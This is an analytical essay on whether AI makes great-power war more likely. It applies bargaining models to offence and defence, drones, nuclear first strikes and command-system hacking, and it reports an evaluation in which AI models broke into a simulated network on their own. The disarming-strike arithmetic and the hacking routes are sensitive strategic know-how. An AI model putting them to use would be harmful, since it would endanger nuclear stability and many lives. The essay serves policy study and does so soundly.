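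Fearon expects negotiations to fail more often when the range is narrow, though he calls this "something of a conjecture". Even a narrow range contains a deal, so low costs are dangerous mainly in combination with something else, such as disagreement about who would win. If A puts its own chance of winning at *p*₁ and B puts A's chance at *p*₂, a deal exists only if *p*₁ − *p*₂ is less than *c*ᴬ + *c*ᴮ. The two governments can therefore disagree by up to 40 percentage points and still find a deal when war costs each side 0.2, but by only 20 when it costs 0.1.

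A first-strike advantage also narrows the range. If attacking first raises either side's chance of winning by *f*, then A demands *f* more and B concedes *f* less, so the range shrinks to *c*ᴬ + *c*ᴮ − 2*f*. With costs of 0.1 each, a first-strike advantage of 10 percentage points eliminates the range.

A change in the balance of power shifts the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war without narrowing it, but the existing division may then fall outside that range. Suppose A holds half the territory, war would cause each side losses worth 10% of the territory, and AI raises A's chance of winning all of it from 60% to 70%. A would now rather fight than settle for less than 60%. B can still avoid war by giving up more territory, but only if it notices the change in time and trusts A not to demand more.

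These distinctions help in assessing *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, a 2025 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak. RAND, where they work, lists their six hypotheses, which affect the bargain in different ways:

| How AI might lead to war | What it would do to the bargain |
|---|---|
| A military or economic lead makes aggression look promising | Moves the range away from the existing arrangement |
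| A government attacks to stop a rival from pulling ahead | Makes today's deal hard to trust tomorrow |
| War costs fewer lives and less equipment | Narrows the range |
| Leaders divert anger about AI's social effects into a foreign war | Gives leaders a private benefit from fighting |
| A military system acts by accident or out of control | Starts the fighting before anyone has rejected a deal |
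| AI advisers give leaders wrong or hawkish advice | Increases disagreement about who would win |

Burdette and his co-authors doubt that any of these would directly trigger a major war. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight and international institutions provide safeguards. This seems a reasonable forecast for the near future, but some of those restraints could weaken. Human oversight, for example, is less effective if the people in charge rely on the same AI system that gave the bad advice.

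### Does AI favour the defender?

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon guesses that AI will help defenders more than attackers once several states have it. AI improves surveillance and targeting for everyone, but an army taking territory has to cross open ground, where it is exposed. He sees no reason why better targeting should help attackers' suppressive fire more than defenders' fire at advancing troops. Defenders could also use much more sophisticated, remotely controlled mines.

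Alex Weisiger makes a compatible argument for Perry World House. Modern defenders disperse, hide, and give up ground to gain time. An AI system might find the route through such a defence with the fewest losses, but the attacker would still lose heavily. Germany famously outwitted its opponents when it conquered France in 1940, but its plan was a huge gamble, because French and British commanders could have cut off and encircled the German army if they had recognised the plan sooner. AI might pick better gambles, but they would still be risky.

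Fearon makes an exception for a state that gets a usable advantage first. Azerbaijan adopted drones early, which helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. China might use AI targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon expects defenders to respond by moving and hiding their missiles, aircraft and submarines, but they need time to do so. The danger is therefore greatest while only one side has the new capability. How long this lasts depends on how well each side's armed forces absorb AI, as well as on who has the better software. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, thinks absorption is the main factor in AI's military impact.

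*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, by Burdette and his RAND colleagues (2026), examines four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. It does not give a single verdict on whether AI favours attack or defence. It recommends that the US military use AI in ways that take advantage of mass, deception, delegated command and resistance to cyberattack.

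The argument for mass uses Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War. It assumes that every unit can fire at the enemy throughout the battle, so a larger force both deals more damage and spreads the damage it takes over more units. Fighting strength is then

- (quality of each unit) × (number of units)².

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives an example based on the RAND study, in which 300 autonomous jets fight 950 drones and each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone. Each side's strength is its lethality multiplied by the square of its numbers, which gives the jets 810,000 (9 × 300²) and the drones 902,500 (950²). The drones win, with about 300 left when the last jet is shot down. The study estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a simple robotic fighter. At that ratio, the 950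 drones would cost about a third less than the 300 jets.

But the square law applies to both attackers and defenders. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) argues that large numbers of cheap, expendable drones could allow the United States to deter or defeat a major power with larger forces. An aggressor could also buy drones in bulk. The advantage would go to whoever could build and replace them faster, and a government with a temporary lead in production might be tempted to attack while the lead lasted.

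### When attack was easier, great powers fought less

Many scholars of international relations hold that war is more likely when conquest is easy. Fearon tested this idea by comparing 1648–1789 with 1815–1913, using Levy's data on great power wars. He judged whether attack or defence had the advantage from the wars themselves, because he thought it hopeless to classify weapons as offensive or defensive and then add them up. Railways, for example, can carry both invaders and reinforcements. He inferred that defence had the advantage when wars were long and indecisive, and that attack did when they were short and turned on a few decisive battles.

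| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Great power wars | 20 | 4 |
| Great power wars per year | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Average length | 6.7 years | 10 months |
| Average battle deaths among the great powers | 228,000 | 113,000 |

In the earlier period, armies spent much of their time besieging improved fortresses. Many soldiers served unwillingly, so commanders could not let them look for food unguarded in case they deserted. This made invasions slow and expensive. Frederick the Great wrote that the most a prince could hope to gain was "some small city on the frontier" or land that would not repay the cost of the war. Napoleon's large, motivated armies made attack much more effective, as did better roads and, later, railways. Yet great power wars became rarer. If the rate had been the same in both periods, the chance of four or fewer of the 24 wars falling in the later period would be only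 about 1 percent.

Fearon argues that easier conquest makes war more dangerous for the people who start it. When defence is strong, a ruler can fight over a border province without risking the capital, but when attack is strong, a few lost battles can bring down the regime.

He illustrates this with a government that values a share *x* of its region at √*x*, so it fears losing its last territory more than it wants extra. If total victory and total defeat are equally likely, the government values fighting as much as a guaranteed 25 percent of the region. If an even split is a third, equally likely outcome, that figure rises to 32 percent. With two such governments, the bargaining range covers 50 percent of the region when wars are decisive and about 35 percent when stalemate is possible. The possibility of stalemate makes war more attractive even though the technology favours neither side.

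Between 1648 and the French Revolution, no major power's monarch lost the throne after a war. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Randolph Siverson and Gary Woller, whose work Fearon cites, found that about 19 percent of regimes that went to war between 1815 and 1975 fell violently during the war or within three years of its end. The figure was 44 percent for regimes that started a war and lost it. Governments also seem to have become more selective about starting wars. Major powers won slightly more than half of the wars they started before 1800 and 74 percent of those they started in the nineteenth century.

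This last finding also points to a weakness in Fearon's measure. If governments start only the wars they expect to win quickly, wars will be short even if technology hasn't changed, so their length partly reflects political caution. Fearon also compares only two periods, and many other things changed between them. He himself attributes part of the change to the French Revolution, after which rulers had to justify their wars to the public. He also reports evidence for the conventional view. Distance helps defenders, and 88 percent of interstate wars since 1815 were between states that shared a border or were within 150 miles of each other by sea.

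The study is too limited to show that easy conquest causes peace, but it undermines the assumption that helping defenders always prevents war. If AI makes front lines nearly impossible to break, governments might fight more often over marginal territory because they would be less afraid of losing everything. Nuclear weapons limit this danger between states that have them. Fearon argues that these weapons favour the defender but also make war riskier, since even a fight on the edge of a nuclear state's territory might escalate.

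### Better information and better deception

If both sides had better information about each other, they should disagree less about who would win. Lonergan expects AI to help deterrence if it lets governments judge each other's abilities and intentions more accurately, provided the systems are reliable and their data isn't badly biased. But *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff based on interviews with senior national security officials and other experts, warns that a better view of a rival can encourage "adventurism" by making victory look achievable. It can also reveal gaps in the rival's defences.

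The problem is worse when a government can't reveal what it knows without losing the advantage. Suppose A secretly finds a way to shut down B's air defences, which raises A's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent. If A tells B, B will fix the flaw. If A keeps quiet, B still thinks the chances are even and won't see why it should concede more. If fighting would set each side back by the equivalent of 10 percent of what is in dispute, A will accept no less than 70 percent and B will offer no more than 60, so they can't reach a deal.

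Secrets like this may be hard to keep and hard to detect. Pruet and colleagues think AI might work out protected information from public data, or rediscover secret technology from the underlying physics, without any spying. This could happen inside a data centre, where a rival could observe little. They also suggest that AI could plan further ahead than a human staff and set traps whose danger becomes clear only several moves later. A small lead in planning might then suddenly matter a great deal. Weisiger is more sceptical about superior planning in war. He argues that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant part of the time, because skilled opponents take care to be unpredictable.

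AI may also make enemy forces harder to find. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND researchers describe "fog of war machines" that would coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage. No known method can quickly combine data from many sensors in every case, so a force that hides cleverly can overwhelm a much richer opponent's search. This would help a defender's forces survive a surprise attack. But an attacker could hide its preparations in the same way, and both governments would find it harder to judge who was stronger.

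If both sides can get into each other's military computers, neither knows whether its own systems will work, or whether a failure is due to sabotage or an ordinary fault. This uncertainty makes any complex operation riskier, and Fearon thinks it could be "a mild force for peace" as long as the two sides are roughly equal. In the bargaining model, if each government lowers its estimate of its own chances in an attack by 10 percentage points, the bargaining range widens by 0.2.

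A one-sided lead in AI would make attack more attractive. A state that could find every intruder in its own systems while disabling its rival's communications could attack with much more confidence, at least for a while. Fearon doesn't know whether such a lead is realistic, or whether a state could gain it without its rival finding out.

The RAND researchers are hopeful about cyber defence. Attackers now need only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything, so defenders should gain the most if AI writes software with far fewer flaws. However, an intruder who took over the AI security system would control the whole network. Secure software would make surprise cyberattacks harder, but it would also remove some of the doubt that Fearon expects to hold attackers back.

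### Faster decisions

Automation could strengthen deterrence by making retaliation harder to prevent. Lonergan argues that threats are more credible when the response would be fast and large. For example, a government that hopes to seize an island before anyone can react might give up the idea if thousands of autonomous weapons could respond within minutes.

But deterrence also requires reassurance, since a threat gives an opponent a reason to hold back only if the opponent believes that doing so will spare it. Lonergan points out that this reassurance is weaker when nobody can call off an automated response, or when the opponent isn't sure that anyone can.

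The defence analyst Paul Scharre warned of "flash wars" in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He compares them to a flash crash, in which automated trading sends share prices plunging before anyone understands why. A stock exchange can suspend trading, but no one has the authority to suspend a war between great powers. In the bargaining model, war is avoidable because governments have time to make offers. If their machines exchange fire within seconds, leaders might not start negotiating until both countries had suffered losses they felt they had to avenge.

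In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller says there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. Leaders have usually been able to treat an incident as a mistake if they wanted to, which is a good reason to doubt that one malfunctioning drone would cause a world war. The evidence is less reassuring about whole exchanges of fire between automated forces, because it comes from a time when people made almost every decision to fire.

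It is still uncertain how much armed forces will automate. The RAND researchers expect commanders to keep setting goals while local units decide how to meet them, because headquarters and front-line units each know things the other doesn't. AI would make both more capable without removing that difference. This makes it less likely that a single system will run an entire war, but it wouldn't slow an exchange between local units, where a flash war would probably begin. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) describes a dispute in which the Pentagon wanted access to Anthropic's AI models without guardrails, while Anthropic's chief executive warned against weapons that choose whom to kill on their own.

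### Fewer soldiers at risk

Some of the officials and experts that OpenAI's researchers consulted fear that AI will make war politically easier and make "riskless warfare" seem normal. If AI saves both sides' soldiers equally, it favours neither attack nor defence, but it still narrows the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to war. Anything that reduces both sides' losses from war can make war more likely in this way, as Fearon argued in 1997 about medicine and missile defence.

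Uncrewed weapons could also make crises easier to end. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike. He said killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have decided differently if a pilot had died. But governments may send drones where they would not risk a pilot, which creates more incidents. If drones doubled the number of crises but more than halved the chance of each becoming a war, there would be fewer wars.

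The savings in lives may also be smaller than governments expect. Global Security Review's *Beyond the Body Count* notes that American troops were targets during the US campaign against Iran, even without a significant ground campaign. Long-range weapons can reach support forces and bases, and uncrewed forces do little to protect cities, power stations or ports. A democratic government that worries mostly about military deaths may find war much less harmful with uncrewed forces, but one that worries about its economy or its own survival may see hardly any difference.

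### What drones and AI targeting have done in recent wars

The war in Ukraine supports the argument that new technology helps defenders hold ground. Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* discusses the analyst Michael O'Hanlon's view that drones have revolutionised fighting at close range. Mass-produced drones have taken over much of artillery's role, and almost nothing can move unobserved along a static front of about 600 miles. Both sides have adapted with jamming equipment and simple netting, as Weisiger notes, so no single innovation has given either a lasting breakthrough. But human pilots can do much of this with cheap drones, so it is hard to say how much AI has contributed.

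Attack has looked easier when the goal was to destroy targets rather than take territory. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and used them against airfields. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran. AI helped combine intelligence, prioritize targets and plan the strikes. Armed forces have also used AI in Gaza and Venezuela.

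So AI may make invasion less attractive and bombing more attractive. For great powers, a stronger defence on the ground would matter most in a dispute over territory, such as Taiwan. It would do less to prevent a missile campaign against bases, satellites or factories. The United States bombed other countries heavily long before it had these tools, so the number of targets in Iran does not show that AI made the war more likely. Only evidence about how US leaders made the decision could show whether lower expected costs changed it.

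These wars are also a biased sample, because they are all cases in which deterrence failed or nobody tried it. If AI-equipped defences persuaded a government not to attack, there would be no war to study. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 before the strength of drone defences was clear, so the invasion isn't evidence that such defences fail to deter. Future aggressors can learn from Russia's losses, but they may conclude that Russia fought badly and that they would do better, much as European leaders before 1914 expected short wars despite the growing power of defensive weapons.

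None of these wars was a direct conflict between nuclear-armed rivals. Neither Ukraine nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons and both used drones when they fought in 2025, but the fighting lasted only four days.

When a rival has nuclear weapons, soldiers' lives are only a small part of the possible cost of war. Suppose again that AI cuts the conventional cost of war from 0.2 to 0.1 for each side. If both governments put the chance of nuclear escalation at 5 percent, and a nuclear war would cost each of them 20 times what the disputed territory is worth, the nuclear risk adds 1 to each side's expected cost. Both would then prefer any division of the territory to fighting, with or without AI. But if they put the chance at only 0.5 percent, the nuclear risk adds 0.1, and AI shrinks the bargaining range from 0.6 to 0.4. A lower conventional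 cost is therefore most dangerous between great powers when their leaders feel sure that a war will stay conventional.

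## Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

The damage from nuclear retaliation can outweigh almost any gain from attacking, but only if some of the defender's weapons survive the attack. A disarming first strike is an attempt to destroy or disable all of those weapons before the defender can use them. A successful one could start and end a great power war within hours, as Govind Pimpale points out in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, because the defender would be at the mercy of the attacker's remaining weapons. Much of the disagreement about AI and nuclear deterrence is about how close to perfect such a strike would have to be, and how close AI could bring it to that standard.

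### What a disarming strike must achieve

Nuclear weapons are small enough to hide and easy to deliver by missile, and each does so much damage that missing even a few could be catastrophic. The political scientist Daryl Press, in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, concludes that an attacker must find and destroy nearly all of them. It would face several kinds of target at about the same time:

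- **Submarines.** The attacker has to find every missile submarine at sea and sink it before it fires. One submarine can carry dozens of warheads, so a single miss could ruin the whole attack.
- **Mobile launchers.** These are trucks or trains that carry missiles and can move while the attacker's own missiles are in flight.
- **Bombers.** Some may be airborne or hidden, and crews can load them later from buried stores of bombs.
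- **Silos.** The attacker knows where these are, but thick concrete protects the missiles inside.
- **Command systems.** These include the leaders, the warning radars and the links that carry a launch order. Disabling them only delays retaliation, so the attacker still has to destroy the weapons before the links recover.

Even very small failure rates add up across so many targets. If an attacker has a probability *s* of destroying each target, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all *n* targets is *s*ⁿ. With 100 targets and a 99 percent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is about 37 percent.

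| Number of targets | 95% success on each | 99% success on each | 99.9% success on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | Almost zero | 5% | 74% |

Small arsenals are much easier to destroy, which is one reason Press warns that further nuclear disarmament could be dangerous. Conventional weapons are becoming accurate enough to attack nuclear forces, so a treaty that cuts only nuclear weapons would reduce the number of targets without limiting the conventional weapons that could hit them.

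The calculation depends heavily on the outcomes being independent, and with AI they might not be. Suppose one program tracks all 100 targets and works perfectly, except for a 1 percent chance that it contains a flaw that makes every shot miss. Each target still has a 99 percent chance of being hit, but the chance of hitting them all rises from 37 percent to 99 percent. A centralised AI system could therefore make a perfect strike more likely without improving the odds against any single target. It would also create a 1 percent chance of missing every target, and the attacker might have no way to check for the flaw in advance.

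### How AI could help an attacker

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, published in International Security, Press and his colleague Keir Lieber argued that better accuracy and sensors had already made nuclear forces more vulnerable by 2017. They estimated that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance three decades later. Press puts the chance that two warheads from land-based American missiles would destroy a Russian silo at 79 percent in 1985 and about 96 percent now.

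Even destroying 96 percent of 200 silos would leave about eight intact. Attackers used to be limited to two warheads per silo because the explosion of one could destroy the next, but better accuracy has greatly reduced this problem. If each warhead has the same independent chance of success, a third warhead per silo cuts the expected number of surviving silos to 1.6, and a fourth cuts it to 0.3. A government with 800 warheads to spare could therefore hope to destroy the whole field. This serious threat to silos comes mostly from better guidance rather than AI.

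AI matters more for targets that move or hide. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed three ways AI might undermine deterrence: by helping to find and target an opponent's launchers all at once, disabling its command networks, or improving missile defences.

The first route relies on sensor fusion, or combining readings from many instruments into a single picture. Satellites, drones and sensors on the ground and under the sea now collect far more data than people can examine, and Press expects AI to get better at picking out launchers and submarines from the background. The Modern War Institute adds that advanced AI might detect submarines from their wakes or tiny temperature changes in the water.

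Finding a mobile launcher once is not enough to destroy it, because it can move before a missile arrives. Suppose it can drive 20 kilometres in the half hour the missile takes, and a warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres. If the launcher can go in any direction, the attacker would need at least 45 warheads to cover everywhere it could be. Tracking it continuously and correcting the missile's course in flight would reduce this to one or two. But hackers could exploit a missile that accepts corrections. One expert told Press that if enemy weapons accepted such updates, "we'd be in there in a minute", and Press says that American nuclear weapons generally do not depend on outside signals.

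Submarines can also go from the safest part of an arsenal to the most vulnerable without their owner noticing, a weakness Press calls "fail-deadly." This happened to the Soviet Union during the Cold War, but that doesn't mean every country's submarines are in danger now. In *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press gave no valid technical basis for doubting that American submarines would survive. Lieber and Press themselves expected the most powerful countries to be able to protect their forces and weaker ones to struggle.

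Missile defence could make up for some of the attacker's misses. Press notes that the US Navy's new radars are 35 times more sensitive, which greatly enlarges the area a few ships can protect. Defences that could never stop a full attack might "mop up" a few surviving missiles. In the example with 100 targets, suppose each survivor fires one missile and defences stop 90 percent of these. Each target then has a 0.1 percent chance of getting a missile through, so the chance that none gets through rises from 37 to 90 percent. This makes the combination more worrying than either technology alone, although real missiles may carry several warheads and many decoys.

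### What an attacker can't know in advance

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even superintelligent AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike reliable. Thousands of uncertain steps involving sensors, missiles and people would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole sequence. A very capable AI system might estimate the odds, but the attacker would have no good way to tell whether to trust the estimate.

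A defender can also deliberately make its behaviour unpredictable. If a commander privately tosses a coin to decide where to send a submarine, an AI system can't predict the result because it lacks the information. Decoys are another option. According to the Modern War Institute, underwater drones could imitate the signature of a missile submarine, and AI could splice false images into an opponent's satellite feed.

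These tactics are central to *Deterrence under uncertainty*, a book by the RAND researcher Edward Geist. In a review of the book, Karadeniz (2025) reports Geist's view that ambiguity, mobility and complicated surroundings will keep helping forces to avoid detection, however good automated tracking becomes. Geist goes further than Fearon. According to Fearon's summary, Geist argues from theoretical computer science that some of the necessary sensor fusion is intractable, perhaps even for quantum computers.

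Part of the difficulty is matching launchers from one image to the next. If a satellite photographs ten identical launchers and another passes over after they have moved, there are about 3.6 million ways to match the launchers in the two pictures. Adding ten convincing decoys raises that to about 2 billion billion. A computer need not check every possibility, but it does need some clue that tells the vehicles apart, and more computing power can't supply one if the pictures don't contain it.

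Still, intractability is a weaker barrier than it sounds, because an attacker would settle for a good approximation. Delivery companies plan good routes for their vans even though finding the best route is intractable when there are many stops. But the attacker's approximation would have to miss almost nothing, against an opponent who is trying to make it fail.

Fearon's point about testing also needs a qualification, because an attacker can rehearse much of the search in peacetime. Press describes how the United States studied Soviet patrols, placed sensors along their routes and practised following submarines for decades. But an attacker can't rehearse destroying all the weapons at once while the other side reacts. So AI could give an attacker justified confidence that it knows where the weapons are, but much less confidence that the attack would work.

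If missiles did become vulnerable, countries would have other ways to deliver a bomb. Fearon mentions smuggling small devices into an opponent's country, hiding weapons on the seabed or in distant orbits, and moving missile submarines into large lakes, beyond the reach of an enemy navy. Concerns about American missile defence seem to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, which makes them harder to intercept.

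These alternatives make it hard to see how any country could gain lasting immunity from nuclear retaliation. But some take years to build, and a fast-moving AI leader might not give its rival that long. They can also be dangerous. If a government found a foreign nuclear bomb hidden in one of its ports, the discovery could start the war that the bomb's owner hoped to deter. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore deterrence may bring new risks.

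Even a big lead in AI seems unlikely to make possible a reliable strike against a large and varied arsenal, such as that of the United States or Russia. This is less clear for a smaller arsenal whose owner has few submarines or poor information about how well they are hidden.

### Hacking a nuclear command system

A cyberattack that blocked all launch orders might work without the attacker having to find every weapon. Hidden submarines and launchers would be useless while orders were blocked, unless their crews had authority to fire without an order.

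AI has become much better at hacking since most of this literature appeared. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated computer networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a well-protected simulated company network without human help in every completed run. The models had to find their own way in, because AISI had not planted one. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

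The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, there were no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Other tests suggest that models still cannot breach the hardest targets. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of hard challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the most difficult ones.

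Attacking a nuclear command system differs from attacking a company network in more than difficulty. Much of the system has no connection to the internet, and its design is secret. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib point out in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that the weapons themselves rely on fairly primitive technology, are not networked and can't be hacked directly. The American command system alone has more than 250 separate parts on the ground, in space, in the air and under the sea, according to the Modern War Institute. An attacker would have to block every route an order could take, at a moment of its choosing, and keep them all blocked until its missiles arrived. A failed attempt might warn the target or start a war, so the attacker might not get to try again, as a tester can on a simulated network.

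Isolation is not complete protection, though. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian centrifuges whose controls were not connected to the internet. Submarines and mobile launchers also have to receive outside signals. Fearon suggests strong encryption combined with random code tables printed on paper, and stricter isolation where possible. He also expects that AI that can find these weaknesses would help defenders find them first, if both sides have it. The AISI result makes that condition more important. It is good evidence that AI can now break into systems on its own, even when competent people tried to secure them, but it is little evidence about whether AI can cross a physical gap.

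### When an imperfect strike is tempting

Scholars disagree about how likely retaliation must be to deter an attack. Press describes optimists who think even a small chance of losing a few cities is enough, and pessimists who want retaliation to be assured, because deterrence has to work on aggressive leaders in desperate situations. Nearly all nuclear-armed governments have sided with the pessimists when planning their forces. China was the exception for decades, but it has begun building a force that could assure retaliation.

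In calm times the optimists are probably right, since even a strike with a 90 percent chance of complete success would carry a 10 percent risk of nuclear retaliation. Fearon thinks a planned strike out of the blue is unlikely, partly for this reason. He worries more about crises in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

In a crisis like that, even a partial improvement can greatly strengthen the incentive to strike first. Suppose a government expects to lose 100 million people if its rival strikes first, 60 million if it strikes first, and nobody if neither side attacks. Striking first lowers its expected losses only if it thinks the chance that its rival will attack is above 60 percent. If AI cuts the expected losses from striking first to 20 million, this threshold drops to 20 percent. The rival can do the same calculation and conclude that an attack has become more likely,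 which gives it more reason to strike first too.

All of this could happen even if the technology doesn't work, because the thresholds depend on what leaders believe. A country that secretly learns to track its rival's submarines may become bolder, but the rival won't feel threatened by the new ability until it finds out. Falsely boasting of the same ability gives a country no real military option, but it may frighten the rival into a dangerous response. The Modern War Institute therefore advises American officials to be careful about promising AI wonder weapons.

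Goldstein and Salib describe how far such responses might go. A government that feared an AI-assisted assassination of its leader could give more officers the authority to launch. It could build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone regularly sends a coded signal to stop it. It could even threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory, hoping that the prospect of climate damage would deter everyone. Each measure would make it harder to disarm the country by surprise, but would also make an accidental or unauthorised nuclear war more likely.

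Winter-Levy and Lalwani similarly argue in the interview with Rodriguez that even if deterrence survives, AI could encourage arms races and riskier deployments and leave leaders dangerously little time to respond. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concludes that states seem less likely to adopt AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed when they are confident their weapons would survive an attack. If so, protecting a rival's confidence in its own arsenal can make both countries safer.

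Uncertainty may also make leaders cautious. If AI fills the world with decoys and false signals, a government can't be sure how many enemy weapons its first strike would miss, which is a reason not to attack. But it also can't be sure whether it is already under attack, because its own warning systems could be wrong, and that doubt encourages a first strike. The overall effect probably depends on which doubt is greater. The Modern War Institute quotes Geist's judgement that it is "far from obvious" what a world dominated by deception would mean for stability.

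Conventional attacks short of a disarming strike could also be dangerous. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons during their 2025 war. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons. A government that believed its enemy could use AI to find all its launchers might have reacted differently, because it would have had more reason to see a limited strike as the start of a disarming one.

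Deterrence could also survive but prevent fewer kinds of conflict. Fearon compares a war between nuclear powers to an auction won by the side willing to run the greater risk of escalation rather than the side with the stronger army. North Korea can deter an invasion by far richer countries because its government cares more about its own survival than they do about removing it. But Goldstein and Salib point out that nuclear threats are not very credible when less is at stake. A country with a large lead in AI might win proxy wars or dominate disputed seas even if it could never safely invade its rival.

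### Who would decide to launch

Governments have said more about human control of nuclear launches than about most other military uses of AI. In 2022, Britain, France and the United States committed to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control those decisions. These are political commitments rather than treaties with inspections.

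Russia's position is more ambiguous. The Modern War Institute reports that Russia has kept Perimeter, a partly automated Soviet system that can pass launch authority to lower-ranking officers if a nuclear attack cuts off the leadership. Russia's Poseidon is designed to operate autonomously while carrying a nuclear warhead. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch nuclear weapons "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system, though this could refer to standing orders rather than a computer. Some American analysts have proposed an AI-enabled dead hand for the United States.

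A country might want automatic retaliation because killing its leaders would not prevent it. But a mistake could launch an attack with nobody there to stop it, and small risks add up across countries and years. If five countries each had an automatic system with a 0.1 percent chance per year of launching by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken launch in fifty years would be about 22 percent.

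Keeping a person in charge of the final decision removes only part of this danger. Herbert Lin of Stanford University notes, as reported by the Modern War Institute, that promises to keep humans "in the loop" often leave unclear whether people must also assess the early warnings and recommend the targets. The head of American nuclear forces told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would help "enable and accelerate human decision-making". A president with ten minutes to respond might formally make the choice while relying on an AI system for the warning, the estimate of its reliability and the list of options. The Arms Control Association warns that leaders under stress tend to trust such systems too much, even when the output is wrong but presented with confidence. A commitment to human control of warning and targeting, as well as the launch order, would address more of the risk, but neither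 side could easily check that the other was keeping it.

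## Would the race to build advanced AI deter attacks or provoke them?

A government that fears a rival's AI might attack before the rival finishes building it, for example by hacking or bombing the data centres where the rival's companies train their models. Some writers think this makes the AI race itself a possible cause of war. Others think the prospect of such attacks would discourage governments from trying to dominate through AI.

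### Why a rival's promises may not be enough

In the bargaining model from Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), two governments could avoid a preventive war if the rising state could credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. The declining state would like to accept such a promise, but both governments know it will be worthless once the rising state is dominant, as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains.

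The rising state could try to make up for this by conceding more now. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that concessions fail if power shifts far and fast enough, because the declining state can get more by fighting while it is still strong. Powell finds the same mechanism in disputes over things that themselves bring power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Advanced AI could be an extreme case.

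A small model shows how large the shift has to be. Suppose two governments divide something worth 1 per year. The declining state would win a war today with probability *p*, and the winner keeps everything. War costs the declining state a share *c* of the whole stake. It values next year's benefits at *d* times this year's, and by next year its chance of winning will have fallen by *s*. Then

- fighting now is worth (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *d*);
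- waiting is worth at most 1 + *d* × max(0, *p* − *s* − *c*) / (1 − *d*).

The 1 is everything the rising state could hand over this year. After that, the rising state will give only what the declining state could get by fighting, which may be nothing. With *p* = 0.5, *d* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.2, fighting now is worth 3 to the declining state. If the balance of power isn't changing, waiting is worth up to 3.7. But if the declining state's chance of winning is about to fall from 50 to 42 percent, waiting is worth at most 2.98, so it attacks.

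| Cost of war (*c*) | Smallest one-year fall in the chance of winning that leads to war |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 percentage points |
| 0.2 | 8 percentage points |
| 0.3 | 9 percentage points |
| 0.4 or more | No fall is large enough |

Raising the cost of war makes little difference until it reaches 0.4, which rules out war completely. At that cost, fighting is worth no more to the other state than having the whole stake for one year, which the rising state can offer.

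The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning a war falls by 24 percentage points in one year, it attacks. If the same fall takes four years, at 6 points a year, the rising state has time to compensate the declining state and there is no war.

### When being overtaken is worse than surrender

The zero in the formula assumes that a declining state can always give up whatever is in dispute and be left alone. Some governments may fear that a rival with superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, would go further and overthrow them. Suppose being overtaken would cost such a government *L* per year on top of losing the stake. With the same *p* and *d*, and a shift large enough to leave it helpless, it attacks if

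- *c* < 0.4 + 0.9 × *L*.

If *L* is 1, the government will accept a war costing up to 1.3 times the stake, instead of 0.4 times. In the earlier example of nuclear escalation, a 5 percent chance of nuclear war brought the total cost of fighting to 1.2 times the stake. That would normally be more than enough to prevent war, but it would not stop this government because it is below the 1.3 limit.

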